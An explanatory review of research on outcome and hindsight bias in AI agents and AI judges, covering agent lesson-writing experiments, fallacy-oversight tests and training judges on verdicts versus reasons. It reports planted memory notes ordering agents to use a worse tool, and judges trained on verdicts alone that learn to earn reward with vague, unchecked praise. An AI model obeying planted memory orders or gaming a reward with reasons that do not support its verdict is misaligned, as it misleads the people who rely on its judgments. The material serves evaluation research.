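Nakayashiki tried two changes to the lesson-writing instructions. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat one result as evidence, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

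| Model | Original instructions | Told to judge the decision | Same instruction for both results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
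| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Qwen and DeepSeek made more than half of the bad choices under the original instructions, so the average describes few of the models well. Because each model read only its own lessons, the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they use them.

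Telling the model to judge the decision cut the average rate by about a third. A similar reminder to the students in 1988 did not remove their bias either. The single instruction cut the rate by nearly three quarters, but it differs from the original in two ways, and we can't tell from the experiment which one helped. Neither the reminder nor the single instruction lowered the rate much for Mistral Large 4.

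All the failures in this experiment were due to bad luck. An agent that readily concludes nothing needs to change might also keep using a tool that has broken, and Nakayashiki did not test for this. A developer would want to test either instruction on both kinds of failure before adopting it.

Another note was an order to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 answers, but both followed their own misleading lessons more than 10% of the time. A test that only plants bad orders in an agent's memory would have missed the problem in these two models.

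The 11.6% doesn't estimate how often working agents make this mistake, because the tasks were invented, the models named a tool without running it, and each model read a single lesson once. Real agents collect many lessons and often have no reliable log to check them against. Lacking a reliable log might make them depend more on a misleading lesson, or having many lessons might dilute its effect.

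### Blame and hindsight in language models

Nakayashiki measured which tool a model would choose, not how it would judge a person. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b on materials from eight psychology experiments, including one on hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki's summary, knowing the outcome affected the models much more than it affected people.

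Across the eight experiments, Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to exaggerate the effects seen in people, partly because the models' answers varied less. When an effect is reported as Cohen's d, a larger value does not by itself mean that the model's verdict moved further, because d also grows as answers vary less. If a bad outcome raises blame by one point in both groups, and the standard deviation is 2 points for people and 0.5 for a model, then d is 0.5 for people and 2 for the model. Low variation is also a problem for anyone who uses one model in place of many raters, because the model's mistakes will repeat instead of averaging out.

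All four models are now obsolete, and their results are weak evidence about current ones. Nakayashiki's October 2026 review of related work cites no newer experiment of this kind on moral luck. Some work on hindsight is more recent. All 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested showed hindsight bias, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a study by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) in which models compared patients' medical timelines. When the models could see what happened later, their judgements shifted in the direction of hindsight. Some of that shift may be legitimate, since a later test result can reveal what was wrong with a patient all along.

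Models may also have trouble ignoring information they already have, as Fischhoff's students did. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites evidence that models have limited ability to forecast an event as if they had no information about it. As its title indicates, asking a model for several estimates instead of one does not reliably correct its biases.

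Hindsight can also get into the description of a case. A doctor who writes up a patient's history after the diagnosis is likely to include the symptoms that turned out to matter and leave out the distractions. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits tests of medical AI agents for hindsight in how researchers construct the cases and in the simulators they use. A model that finds such a case easy is not showing hindsight bias, because the description gives it more useful evidence. But a judge that sees the complete case may mark an agent down for missing something the agent could not yet see.

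Nobody seems to have run the simplest test, which would be to give a current model the bypass case with each ending in separate sessions and compare its ratings of the physician. CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in AI judges, leaves out outcome bias, and so does Malberg and colleagues' list.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A student who makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out gets the right answer by luck. When a language model judges such work, the reasoning corresponds to the decision and the final answer to the outcome. A model that accepts the reasoning because the answer is right makes much the same mistake as someone who praises a reckless gamble because it paid off.

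A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easier to reach by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that language models very rarely reached a correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, because so many wrong answers are possible. But when models had to pick the better of two replies, they often picked correctly and gave a flawed explanation.

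Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and that sound and unsound reasoning are equally likely before we see the answer. If unsound reasoning is right 1% of the time, as it might be in mathematics, a right answer raises the probability that the reasoning was sound to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99%. If unsound reasoning is right half the time, as in a choice between two replies, the probability rises only to about 64%. Judging reasoning by its answer is therefore fairly safe when unsound reasoning is rarely right, but unreliable when it is often right.

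*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that checking the reasoning directly usually takes more ability than judging the final answer, because a judge has to verify many intermediate steps. It also notes that developers typically train reasoning models on whether the answer is correct, without supervising the quality of the reasoning, so flawed arguments for correct answers can survive training.

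One of CALM's tests, called fallacy oversight, measures whether judges notice bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion. It starts with two correct answers to a mathematics or science question, one clearer than the other. A language model then rewrites the clearer answer so that its reasoning is nonsense but its conclusion stays the same. A judge that preferred the clearer answer before the rewrite should now prefer the other one.

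Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave 500 such pairs to seven language models. They counted how often each judge kept its original verdict, then subtracted how often it changed that verdict when they repeated the original question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, kept 38% of its verdicts and changed 3% on repetition, which gives 35 overlooked flaws per 100.

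| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. These models are much cheaper than ordinary language models, so developers may use them for large numbers of ratings. The models missed between 1 and 12 flaws per 100.

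Most of these numbers are low, but the test is easy. In one rewritten answer, the price of a pen depends on unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that catches this may still miss a single unjustified step in an otherwise sensible proof. GPT-4o also did better than most of the newer models, which suggests that the test does not measure general ability to check an argument.

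Both answers in each pair are also correct, so a judge that scores only results has no basis for favouring the nonsense. The test shows whether judges consider reasoning at all. To test whether a right answer leads them to rate bad reasoning more leniently, researchers would have to compare a flawed argument that ends in the right answer with a careful one that goes wrong in its last line. That would be closer to comparing a foolish gamble that won with a sensible one that lost.

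Using several AI judges might not help much. Across all their tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When irrelevant details such as an emotional tone or a fake citation changed a typed decision model's verdict, they also changed an ordinary language model's verdict 27% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. As with human raters, a majority vote would not remove these shared errors.

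### Judges trained on their verdicts

A judge can also be right for the wrong reasons. Developers often train an AI judge by rewarding it whenever it picks the same answer as a human rater, whatever explanation it gives. A judge that guesses between two answers earns the reward half the time.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the explanations separately. They took preferences for which human experts had written out their reasons and used a language model to split each explanation into distinct points. An AI judge then listed its own reasons before giving its verdict, and another model matched the two lists, using each of the judge's reasons at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge also found:

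rationale consistency = average of (human points matched / all human points)

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second reply and made four points, including that the first reply left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second reply, but o3 matched three of the expert's points while o3-mini matched none. O3-mini praised the reply's emojis and gave it credit for claiming to be under 100 characters without checking whether it was.

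Over the whole collection, o3-mini chose correctly about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Wang and colleagues call the gap "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its goals, but nothing in their results suggests that these judges were hiding anything.

A low score does not always mean bad reasoning, because a judge may have good reasons that the expert did not mention. The scoring can also cap the result. For example, a judge allowed to list only five reasons can match at most 71% of an expert's seven points. The measure is better for comparing judges than for rating any one of them.

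Wang and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. Some earned a reward for the right verdict alone. For the others, the reward was

reward = verdict score × reasons score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge agrees with the human and 0 if it does not. The reasons score is higher when the judge finds more of the human's points and lists them first. If the human made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reasons score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its second and third reasons match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.29. The judge's overall score is 0 if its verdict is wrong or none of its reasons match.

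| Measure | Before training | Rewarded for the verdict | Rewarded for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general questions | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Judges trained on verdicts alone gave worse reasons than before, although during training they learned to give the right verdict about as often as the other group. Checking details takes effort and earned them no more reward than vague praise, so they came to rely on vague praise.

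The difference showed on new material. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in areas such as mathematics and code, the larger judge was right 75.7% of the time after training on verdicts alone and 82.0% after training on verdicts and reasons. The smaller judge was right 70.0% and 79.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues also used each version of the larger judge to train another language model. On creative writing prompts, that model scored 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% when trained with the other. Rewarding the reasons alone failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

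Economists would expect something like this, because developers can read a judge's reasons, and rewarding the judge for its verdict alone ignores that information. But the reasons a judge writes down may not be what produced its verdict.

The method also depends on the human explanations. If people describe bad luck as bad reasoning, as the Dutch supervisors did in their comments, the AI judge will learn to do the same.
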